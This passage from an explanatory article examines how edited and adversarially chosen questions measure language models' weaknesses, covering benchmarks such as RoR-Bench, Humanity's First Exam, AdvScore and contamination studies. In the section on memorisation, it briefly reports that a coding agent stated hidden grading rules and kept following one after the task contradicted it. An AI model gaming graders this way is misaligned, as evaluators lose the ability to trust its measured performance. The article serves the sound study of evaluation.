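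Seeing the seed question can also mislead models. When Huang, Guo and colleagues put the original problem and its solution in the prompt, nearly all the models did better on the simple edits. On the hard edits, the example helped with some problems but caused errors on others, including ones the models had solved without it, and most models gained less than 5 points overall.

The simple edits were good at exposing memorised training questions. MetaMath-13B, a model built for mathematics, solved 32.3% of the original problems from MATH's training set but only 5.2% of those from its test set. On simple edits of the training problems, its score dropped to 7.3%. It had evidently learned those particular problems but little that helped it solve the same problems with new numbers.

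### Familiar puzzles with one condition changed

Scores fell much more in *Recitation over Reasoning* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2025), which introduced a Chinese-language test called RoR-Bench. Seventeen annotators collected simple problems from the internet, mostly brain teasers and children's puzzles, and changed a condition in each so that it needed a completely different solution. They had to avoid ambiguity and change as few words as possible, and at least one of six moderators checked each pair of original and edited problems. The test has 158 pairs of text problems and 57 pairs with images.

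In one seed, two cars leave cities 300 km apart and drive towards each other at 60 and 70 km/h, so they meet after 300/130 ≈ 2.3 hours. In the edited version they drive away from each other, so they never meet. Yan and colleagues ran each of 23 language models five times on the text problems and used GPT-4o to mark the answers. They also repeated the test after telling the models that the problem was correct as written and that they should follow its literal wording.

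| Model | Original | Edited | Edited, with the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 86.5 | 22.7 | 26.3 |
| OpenAI o1 | 86.1 | 29.9 | 41.0 |
| OpenAI o3-mini (high effort) | 86.0 | 24.9 | 31.0 |
| GPT-4.5 | 80.9 | 26.6 | 37.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77.3 | 26.8 | 35.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 35.3 | 13.2 | 13.5 |

Scores fell by an average of 52 points. Long reasoning had helped models handle simple edits to mathematics problems, but it made hardly any difference here. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 26.8% on the edited problems without long reasoning and 25.1% with it.

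A model might reasonably take an odd condition for a typing error and answer the familiar puzzle instead. The extra instruction was meant to rule this out. It raised o1's score by 11 points, so such misreadings probably explain some of the failures, but most remained. The instruction also made some models pedantic about ordinary problems, and Gemini 2.0 Pro's score on the originals fell from 81.9% to 44.4%.

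Some of the edited problems have no solution, which is unfair to a model that answers as if every problem had one. They make up 32 of the 158 text problems, and DeepSeek-R1 identified fewer than 10% of them as unsolvable. But its overall score implies that it solved only 26–28% of the other 126, so the unsolvable problems are not the main reason for its low score.

The scores fell so far partly because Yan and colleagues chose seeds from classic puzzles that leading models already answered well, which guarantees a high starting score, and asked annotators to make the trap as inconspicuous as possible. The main results compare only models, so it's unclear how many people would fall into the same traps. Some probably would, as people did with the causal problems in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*. RoR-Bench is good evidence that the models of early 2025 often recited the solution to a well-known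 puzzle, but the 52-point fall is a poor estimate of how often a small change would mislead them in ordinary use.

### Right every time

The newest of these tests uses close variants to measure reliability. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, argue that most benchmarks measure the most a model can do and hide how often it fails at easy tasks. Their test has 544 prompts in 136 families of four. Each family has a seed and three variants, which change the wording, objects or layout but keep the underlying logic (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). The variants are therefore closer to the simple edits of *MATH-Perturb* than to its hard ones, and the correct answer changes only if the new objects or layout require it.

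The researchers at Google wrote new seeds for the test. Each had to target a single skill, such as counting objects or following a formatting rule, and be easy to explain and to solve without expert knowledge. A failure had to look absurd for a capable system. In one public prompt, the model must name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. In May and June 2026, the researchers ran each candidate four times on each of five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and kept only those that at least one model got wrong at least once. These five models were older than the best models in the final results.

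The strict score, written family pass⁴, credits a family only if the model gets all 16 answers right, four for each of its four prompts. It is like a consensus score that covers repeated attempts as well as related questions. Faisal reports that each model answered every prompt six times. If a model was right on five of its six attempts at a prompt, the share of groups of four attempts with no mistake is C(5, 4) / C(6, 4) = 5/15, so one mistake lowers that share from 1 to one-third.

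OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best of the 18 models, answering 97.8% of prompts correctly on a single try and getting 92.4% on the strict score. The top five models scored 96–98% on a single try. Their strict scores averaged 85.8%, and the lowest of the five was 80.5%, from Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had a strict score of 73.7%, and the weakest model had 18.6%.

These figures look less alarming than those that independent errors would produce. A model that is right 97.8% of the time, with independent errors, would get 16 answers in a row right only 70% of the time (0.978¹⁶). Astra's 92.4% is much higher, so its errors must be concentrated in a few families, as RoBERTa's were in a minority of the BoolQ sets. A user who avoided those kinds of task would find the model more reliable than its average accuracy.

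The failures are also intermittent. All of the top five models reached 100% on the lenient version of the score, which only requires a model to solve a family within four attempts. The 2020 grammar program, by contrast, would presumably have made the same mistake every time. For these models, asking a question once is a poor way to find a weakness, and a single wrong answer to an edited question may have nothing to do with the edit.

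People also make mistakes on these questions. According to Faisal, four people answered each seed, and the researchers kept it only if at least three were right. People averaged 90.8%, which is lower than the best models' single-try scores even though the selection favoured people. That figure covers one attempt per person, and no human equivalent of the strict score is reported. If people's errors were independent, a person with 90.8% accuracy would get all four prompts in a family right about 68% of the time with one attempt at each, and all 16 answers right about 21% of the time with four attempts at each. Real people would probably do better, because their errors cluster too, but they aren't known to meet the strict standard.

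Most of the remaining errors involve images. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, counts 316 prompts with an image and 228 with text only. Visual perception errors made up 73% of all wrong answers, including 31% from misjudged positions, directions or paths and 23% from miscounted objects. If all of these came from prompts with an image, the models were at least about twice as likely to answer those prompts wrongly as text-only ones. Giving the models more time to reason helped much less with images than with text.

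### Early weaknesses that have closed

Changing the numbers in a problem no longer hurts the best models' performance much. Huang, Guo and colleagues recount that a 2024 benchmark that varied the numbers in MATH problems found relative performance drops of 58–80%. The strongest model it tested was GPT-4. By early 2025, o1-mini and o1-preview performed no worse on problems with simple edits. Those edits change the answer but not the method, much like changing "season 4" to "season 3" in a yes/no question.

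Short trick questions in plain text also fool models much less often than they used to. SimpleBench is a multiple-choice test with more than 200 of these questions, on space and time, social situations and misleading wording. Nine people without specialist knowledge, a small sample, averaged 83.7%. The test's website used to state that people outperformed every model, including the leader at the time, Claude Fable, which scored 81.9%. Its makers have since crossed that statement out. The questions are not edits of existing ones, but they target much the same habit of answering a familiar question instead of the one asked.

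The evidence is less direct for reading comprehension, where the idea of editing began. None of these newer tests uses the BoolQ or DROP contrast sets, and models of late 2026 differ from RoBERTa in almost every respect. Still, RoBERTa missed 29% of the BoolQ edits, while the best current models miss only 2–4% of simple prompts chosen because earlier models had failed on them. Most of those prompts also require looking at a picture. Current models would therefore probably have little trouble with a question like "Did George Washington live in the White House?"

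It's less clear what has happened with edits that require a new method. The results in *MATH-Perturb* and RoR-Bench end with models from early 2025, and mathematics is one of the areas where AI has improved most since then. The best models lost 14 to 16 points on hard edits, and those losses have probably shrunk. Results on RoR-Bench are harder to predict, because its problems were already easy in 2025 and greater mathematical skill doesn't necessarily make a model notice that two cars are driving apart.

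## What edited questions cannot show about a model's weaknesses

A wrong answer to an edited question shows that a model can fail close to a question it handles well, but right answers can't prove that it would get every nearby question right, because nobody can write and label them all. Gardner and colleagues acknowledge this limit, writing that their contrast sets "only have negative predictive power".

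Even a short question can be edited in many ways. If each word in a ten-word question has 20 sensible replacements, there are 200 ways to change one word and 18,000 ways to change two. The BoolQ contrast sets have about five edits each. If those five were a random sample of the possible edits, a model that fails on 45% of all possible edits would still get all five right 5% of the time (0.55⁵), so a perfect score on one set rules out only very unreliable models. Passing many sets is better evidence, but only about the kinds of edit that the sets contain.

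Gardner and colleagues reply that ordinary test sets have the same limitation, and that contrast sets at least give an upper bound on the share of neighbourhoods a model has mastered. RoBERTa got every question right in 59% of the BoolQ sets. A model that has mastered a neighbourhood gets every question in it right, so if the gold answers are correct, RoBERTa has mastered at most about 59% of these neighbourhoods, and possibly far fewer. Ordinary accuracy gives no such bound. The experts may have chosen harder or easier edits than average, so RoBERTa's 71.1% accuracy on them could be above or below its accuracy on all the neighbours.

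### Edits reflect what people think of changing

The error rate on edited questions is also a poor estimate of how often a model fails in use. Annotators choose the edits, and their choices needn't match what users ask. The error rate in use is

Σ (share of questions of this type in use × error rate on this type)

Suppose a model gets 30% of negated questions wrong and 5% of all others. If negations make up 40% of a test, the model's error rate on it is 15%. If they make up 2% of what users ask, its error rate on their questions is 5.5%. Crowdworkers who edited BoolQ questions often added "no" or "not", although negation is rare in the searches those questions came from.

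Bowman and Dahl (2021) argue in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* that experts tend to write examples of phenomena that researchers already study. Such examples are useful for diagnosing a particular failure but can misdirect a field if they become its main test. Questions from real users are also biased, because people mostly ask a product questions they expect it to handle. BoolQ's seeds came from Google searches, so they presumably share this bias.

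Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) argue in *Dynabench* that the worst case is more interesting than the average case, since critical systems have to cope with it. This is a good reason to look for failures, but the share of edited questions a model gets wrong is not its probability of failure in use. To estimate that probability, researchers would need to measure how often each type of question comes up in use and weight the results accordingly.

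### Questions chosen because a model missed them

A model scores zero on a test made only of its own errors, however good it is. The table shows an example from the randomised study by Kaushik and colleagues. It gives exact match scores on four sets of questions: those that fooled BERT, a random sample of all those that workers wrote against BERT, those that workers wrote without a model, and those from the source of the original training data.

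| Model and number of training questions | Fooled BERT | Random sample of attempts | Written without a model | Original source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT in the loop (23,100) | 0.0 | 29.6 | 32.5 | 73.3 |
| New copies of BERT (11,300) | 8.4 | 28.8 | 33.1 | 66.1 |
| RoBERTa (23,100) | 7.3 | 28.6 | 32.7 | 73.5 |

The new copies had half as much training data and did clearly worse on questions from the original source, yet they beat the model in the loop on the questions that had fooled it. The model's score of zero on those questions therefore reflects how the researchers chose them, not BERT's ability. RoBERTa also did very badly on these questions, so many of them are hard for more than one model.

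The third column is more encouraging for keeping a model in the loop. When the test included the attempts that failed to fool BERT, BERT scored only about 3 points lower than on questions written without a model. RoBERTa, which was not used in the writing, scored about 4 points lower. Trying to fool BERT caused very little of the distortion, most of which came from discarding the questions it answered correctly.

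Bowman (2021) argues in *The Dangers of Underclaiming* that any model that makes errors would score zero on a test consisting of those errors. So would a person, since even a careful reader will disagree with the majority on some debatable questions. If someone agrees with 90% of BoolQ's 3,200 test answers, that person would score 0% on a test made of the other 320 questions. Bowman concludes that absolute scores on such tests are meaningless as measures of ability.

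The same bias probably affects the BoolQ edits, in a milder form. Khashabi and colleagues hired crowdworkers, who used RoBERTa as a guide when editing the questions. RoBERTa scored 68.7% on the resulting test and 71.1% on the edits that experts made without a model. The two tests differ in too many other ways for the 2.4-point difference to measure the size of the bias.

Some of those differences hide part of the bias. The crowdworkers' set includes unedited seeds, which nobody aimed at RoBERTa, and without them the gap would be about 8 points instead of 2.4. The answers in the crowdworkers' set are also less evenly balanced, so always giving the most common answer scores 53.2% there and 50.7% on the experts' edits. RoBERTa covered 33% of the distance from that baseline to a perfect score on the crowdworkers' set and 41% on the experts' edits, a wider gap than the difference in raw scores.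 Several people checked each of the crowdworkers' questions, while one person checked the experts', so the experts' edits may contain more errors that lower RoBERTa's score.

Other differences make the bias hard to measure in either direction. The crowdworkers and the expert may have written questions of different difficulty, and the expert edits have no human score. The workers aimed for low model confidence rather than wrong answers, so the selection was weaker than in the BERT example. The paper doesn't specify whether the RoBERTa model it tested was the same trained copy the workers saw, and a fresh copy would avoid some of the penalty. Even if all the questions were independent, the margin of error on the 2.4-point difference would be about 5 points.

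In a cleaner experiment, researchers would randomly assign editors from one pool to edit the same seed questions with or without RoBERTa in the loop, then check both sets of edits the same way. They would test RoBERTa and a model from another family on both sets. Suppose RoBERTa scored 8 points lower on the edits made with RoBERTa in the loop than on the other edits, and the other model scored 3 points lower. Those edits would then seem to be about 3 points harder in general, and the remaining 5 points would estimate the penalty specific to RoBERTa.

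### Whether the rankings are fair

Low scores for every model would matter less if the test still ranked the models correctly. Bowman and Dahl doubt that it does, because a model can do well on another model's errors by making different errors instead of fewer. Suppose model A gets 100 of 1,000 questions wrong, and those 100 become the test. Model A would score zero, while a model that got a different 100 wrong would answer every test question correctly, even though the two are equally accurate on the full 1,000.

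| Model | Errors on all 1,000 | Errors shared with A | Score on the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 100 | 0% |
| B | 100 | 20 | 80% |
| C | 60 | 50 | 50% |

The test ranks B first, even though C is the best model. It also leaves out any skill A has mastered, so nobody would notice if a later model lost that skill.

In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested this with 18 models and four datasets, two of language inference and two of multiple-choice questions about everyday situations. They used a filter, which let them repeat the experiment with each model as the adversary. The filter trains many simple classifiers on the adversary's internal representations of the examples. It removes the test examples that most of the classifiers get right, then repeats both steps until few such examples remain.

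Stronger adversaries produced harder tests, and the models' ranking changed with the adversary. In almost every case, a model fell several places when the filter used the same pre-trained model, and it never rose. The researchers had fine-tuned the tested models separately from the ones in the filter, so the penalty evidently comes from shared pre-training as well as from the quirks of a single copy. Testing a fresh copy of RoBERTa on questions written against RoBERTa is therefore not enough to remove the bias.

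Some of the change in the models' ranking is probably noise. On MNLI, where guessing gives 33%, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering, but none scored above 45% after the strongest filter. When 18 models score within about 10 points of each other near chance, a few lucky answers can change their order.

There is less evidence about tests that people wrote. RoBERTa scored clearly below chance on the two rounds of ANLI that workers wrote against it, while most other models scored near chance. But only two of the 18 models had served as adversaries for human writers, and stronger models still tended to do better on these tests. Phang and colleagues draw no firm conclusion about human-written sets. This evidence applies even less to edited questions, because a four-word limit leaves an editor less room to exploit one model's quirks.

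Kiela and colleagues think the test should keep changing. On their Dynabench platform, people write or edit examples against current models, other people check the examples those models get wrong, and the next round uses stronger models. To reduce the bias against any one model, they recommend using several models with different designs and training several copies of each. They would also keep the earlier rounds, perhaps with less weight, and add ordinary questions, so that a new model doesn't lose older skills as it improves on the latest weakness.

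These measures reduce the bias but can't remove it. A model outside the group still has an advantage over those inside. Kiela and colleagues concede that they can't account for future models, but assume that a group of good models will make mistakes similar enough to those of later ones. Phang and colleagues add that combining models wouldn't stop a filter from selecting debatable examples. Dynamic tests also cost more. Writing and checking an example cost about $1.00 for ANLI, compared with about $0.50 for SNLI and $0.64 for MNLI, though the extra money may be well spent if the test stays useful for longer.

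Testing each model on questions written to fool it avoids most of the unfairness of using a model in the loop, because no model has the advantage of facing only questions written against another. Both sides of the dispute have suggested a version of this. Bowman and Dahl propose competitions that compare how hard it is to find valid errors in each of several systems, and Kiela and colleagues report the share of attempts that fool a model and pass a human check. In *Beat the AI*, workers most often fooled BiDAF, the weakest of the three models on ordinary questions, and least often fooled RoBERTa, the strongest. The comparison is fair only if equally skilled people spend equal effort on each model.

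### Scoring a test by the gap between people and models

*Is your benchmark truly adversarial?* addresses a related problem, which is how to tell whether a test is still hard for models in particular and not just hard. Its measure, AdvScore, uses item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing. The method estimates a skill β for each person or model, and a difficulty θ and a *discriminability* γ for each question. The probability of a correct answer is

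p = 1 / (1 + e^(−γ(β − θ)))

When skill equals difficulty, the probability of a correct answer is one half. A high γ means that this probability rises steeply with skill. A question that skilled people get right no more often than others has a γ near zero.

The score for one question combines three quantities:

AdvScore = μ / (1 + δ) × (1 + κ)

The margin μ is the probability of a correct answer for a typical skilled person minus that for a typical skilled model, where "skilled" means above the average of one's own group. The discount δ is meant to penalise ambiguous questions, and measures how much the probabilities vary among the most skilled people. The bonus κ rewards questions that separate strong from weak answerers. The integral in its definition equals γ for this model, so κ = 1 − e^(−γ).

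If a question has θ = 0.5 and γ = 2, a typical skilled person with a skill of 1 has a 0.73 chance of answering it correctly, and a typical skilled model with a skill of 0 has a 0.27 chance, so μ = 0.46 and κ = 0.86. If δ is 0.1, the question's score is 0.46 / 1.1 × 1.86 ≈ 0.78. A dataset's score is the average over its questions.

| Dataset | AdvScore | Margin μ | Discount δ | Bonus κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
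| AdvQA | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.93 |
| TrickMe | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.56 |
| FM2 | −0.07 | −0.05 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| Bamboogle | −0.21 | −0.12 | 0.11 | 0.93 |

TrickMe consists of trivia questions that people wrote to fool a model, and FM2 consists of claims to check. When the researchers recalculated the scores with each year's new models, TrickMe's score fell sharply after 2020, and the scores for FM2 and Bamboogle were negative from 2022 on, which means that models did better than people. The newest models in the calculation date from 2024, so AdvQA's score has probably fallen since then too.

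The discount for ambiguity, δ, doesn't reliably measure ambiguity. The researchers calculate it from the fitted probabilities. If a question is so ambiguous that γ = 0, everyone's probability is 0.5, so there is no variation and δ is zero. The question still gets an AdvScore of zero, but only because the margin is also zero. Meanwhile, a clear question that separates good experts from excellent ones is wrongly discounted.

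AdvScore also doesn't settle the dispute about rankings. It compares people as a group with models as a group, and the formula doesn't depend on which model the writers were trying to fool, so a test could have a high AdvScore and still be unfair to one model. AdvScore is good at showing when a test has stopped being harder for models than for people. This requires many human answers, and the researchers collected 1,839 for the 182 questions in AdvQA.

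### Wrong and debatable gold answers

Some apparent weaknesses are mistakes in the test. Suppose a model would answer 95% of yes/no questions correctly, and its errors have nothing to do with mistakes in the gold answers. If a share *e* of the gold answers is wrong, its measured accuracy is

0.95 × (1 − e) + 0.05 × e

An edited set could easily have more wrong gold answers than its source, because the editor has to work out a new answer. If 2% of the gold answers are wrong among the seeds and 10% among the edits, a model that handles both versions equally well could score 93% on the seeds and 86% on the edits. The model would then seem to lose 7 points to small changes in wording, when the gap came from errors in the gold answers.

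*The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of an automatic rewrite that made the original gold answer wrong. The original question was "At what age can you vote?" The rewritten version added several sentences about democratic participation and asked about the United States. The program kept the old answer because the rewrite was supposed to preserve the meaning.

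Many questions have no single correct answer. Bowman and Dahl ask whether someone who ate a burrito ate a sandwich. Most American English speakers would say no, but some regulators have said yes. Bowman and Dahl cite one study that found significant ambiguity in 20% of inference examples and another in which 36% of short answers to Google questions differed significantly from the majority answer. Selecting hard examples makes disagreement more common. When Phang and colleagues used stronger models to filter MNLI and SNLI, the five original annotators had agreed less often about the examples that remained. It is unclear how many of those examples were wrong, ambiguous, or simply difficult.

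Researchers can remove debatable questions or accept more than one answer to them. They can also ask models to predict how people's answers will divide, which suits ambiguous language but requires many more human answers per question. Removing every question that people disagree on also discards some that are hard but clear. For multiple-choice questions, Bowman and Dahl suggest keeping one debatable answer and making all the others plainly wrong, so that a good model should choose the debatable one.

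### Results that go out of date

A correct result about one model can mislead readers a few years later. Bowman calls this underclaiming, and the main example is Jia and Liang's 2017 test with distracting sentences. The best system in that study scored 39 F1 on the harder version. By 2019, BERT had reached 64, and XLNet had reached 69, half the error of the 2017 system. Yet papers continued to cite the 2017 result as evidence about "current" systems.

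Analysis also lags behind new models. In Bowman's random sample of ten papers on pre-trained models from a 2021 conference, none studied a model released after summer 2019, and five studied only BERT. This delay can change the conclusion. On a set of Winograd schemas, BERT did slightly worse than chance, while the later DeBERTa scored 96%. Careful analysis takes time, but the two models are similar enough that researchers could usually have run the same tests on both.

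Bowman worries that exaggerating models' weaknesses damages researchers' credibility. A company that can see its system working has little reason to believe critics who say it understands nothing, and may then ignore their accurate warnings about harm. The same caution applies to edited questions. RoBERTa's 15-point fall on the BoolQ contrast sets is a result for a 2019 model, so a paper that cites it should name the model and the year.

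### Leaked questions and rewritten benchmarks

Age can also inflate scores, because published questions end up in training data. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four public base models (models that have had only pre-training) on 20 benchmarks. Each model received a few solved examples and a question, and could keep writing after it had answered. The models sometimes produced other questions from the same benchmark, with their answers. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems. All four models reproduced some of DROP, between 1.9% and 3.3%. These are minimum figures, because a match had to include the whole passage, question and answer.

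Small edits seem a natural remedy for memorisation, because a memorised answer no longer helps when the correct answer has changed. Sun and colleagues tested 20 automatic ways of rewriting benchmarks, using ten language models that showed no sign, in three checks, of having seen the questions before. They then contaminated each model by training it on the original test. The mild version was one pass through the test mixed with 20,000 other examples, and the intensive version was three passes through the test alone.

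They judged each method by two measures. *Fidelity* is the share of questions on which the clean model gets the same result, right or wrong, before and after the rewrite. *Resistance* is the share of rewritten questions on which the clean and contaminated models get the same result. Comparing individual questions is stricter than comparing averages. A model that gets questions 1 and 2 right in the original and 4 and 5 right in the rewrite has the same accuracy on both, but the two versions may test different things. These are some of the results for MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

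| Change to the test | Fidelity | Resistance (mild) | Resistance (intensive) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.000 | 0.882 | 0.852 |
| Synonyms | 0.935 | 0.888 | 0.859 |
| Six kinds of rewording combined | 0.686 | 0.901 | 0.889 |
| New question that tests recall | 0.655 | 0.971 | 0.965 |
| New question that tests analysis | 0.666 | 0.970 | 0.964 |

No method did well at both reducing the effect of memorisation and keeping the test the same. Light rewording barely reduced the effect, while new questions based on the old ones reduced it greatly but no longer measured quite the same thing. For example, one rewrite turned a question about the products of a chemical reaction into a comparison with other reactions of the same type. A fidelity of 0.66 is also lower than it looks, because a model with 70% accuracy on two unrelated tests would have matching results on 58% of the questions by chance.

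Low fidelity can be acceptable in contrast sets, however, because the edits are meant to find cases where a model gets the seed right and the edit wrong, and each such case lowers the fidelity score. Fidelity matters when the rewritten test is meant to replace the original. None of the 20 methods was a small, human-written edit that changes the answer, so the resistance of such edits is still unknown.

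Memorisation may make answer-changing edits harder. A model that has learned "no" as the answer to a seed may repeat it when the edited question requires "yes". *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* describes a similar problem in an audit of coding agents. Kimi K3.1 stated hidden grading rules in 23% of its attempts, and continued to follow one after the auditors changed the task to contradict it. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) argues that removing the exact questions from the training data isn't enough to prevent such effects, because paraphrases, fragments of solutions and online discussions can remain.

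A model's score can fall after an edit because the model had memorised the seed question or because the edit made the question harder. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reran MaxxBench, which makes small changes to 89 tasks from a coding benchmark. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5%, and Kimi K3.1 Pro from 83.8% to 68.0%. The researchers take this as a sign of overfitting to the original benchmark, which is plausible. But the rerun had no human scores and no model known not to have trained on the original tasks, so some of the fall could be because the changes made the tasks harder.

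Studies disagree about how much leaks affect rankings. When *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* gave no credit for leaked questions, ERNIE's average fell from 85.2 to 68.6, moving it from first to last of the four models. That adjustment is harsh, since ERNIE could presumably have solved some of those questions without the leak. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) examined 47 public models and found that contamination mostly raised their scores by similar amounts. Both findings can be true if most models were trained on similar amounts of leaked test material and a few on far more.

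Writing new questions avoids much of the contamination problem. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 by hiding part of a question and asking the model to fill it in, which is easier for a model that has memorised the question. The researchers conclude that their newly generated problems resist contamination better than existing benchmarks. New questions can also serve as seeds for editing. If both the seeds and the edits stay private until the test, a drop in score from one to the other is much easier to interpret.

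### Checks that make the results easier to trust

The most useful addition to a set of edited questions is a human score on both the seeds and the edits, under the same rules as the models. Researchers can then subtract the drop in human accuracy from the drop in the model's accuracy. A hundred questions are too few for this. If people are right about 90% of the time and different people answer each version, measuring the human drop to within 3 percentage points takes about 770 seeds and 770 edits.

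At least one tested model should come from a family that was not used in the editing. If researchers use a model to guide the edits, they should leave its family out of the ranking or report its score separately. The BERT example suggests that keeping the edits the model answered correctly, provided their gold answers are valid, removes much of the remaining bias.

A balanced test needs enough questions of each edit type, including edits that leave the answer unchanged, to report results for each type separately. The number needed grows quickly as models improve. Bowman and Dahl estimate that a few thousand questions are enough to detect an improvement from 80% to 81%, but that detecting one from 98% to 98.1% takes about a hundred times as many. For the best current models, harder seed questions are likely to be more useful than more edits of easy ones.

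Finally, the margin of error has to take clusters into account, since errors on edits of the same question tend to occur together. If clusters have *m* questions each and ρ is the correlation between results in the same cluster, the usual standard error has to be multiplied by

√(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

RoBERTa got every question right in 41 of the 70 BoolQ sets and about 30% of the edits right in the rest. If the sets were all the same size, this would imply a within-set correlation, ρ, of about 0.6. With 4.84 edits per set, that correlation multiplies the standard error of RoBERTa's 71.1% accuracy by 1.8, from 2.5 to about 4.5 points, and the 95% range becomes roughly 62% to 80%. The 339 edits therefore give only about as much precision as 100 independent questions. When sets differ in size, researchers can get a similar estimate of the standard error by repeatedly drawing whole sets at random,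 with replacement, and recalculating the accuracy each time.
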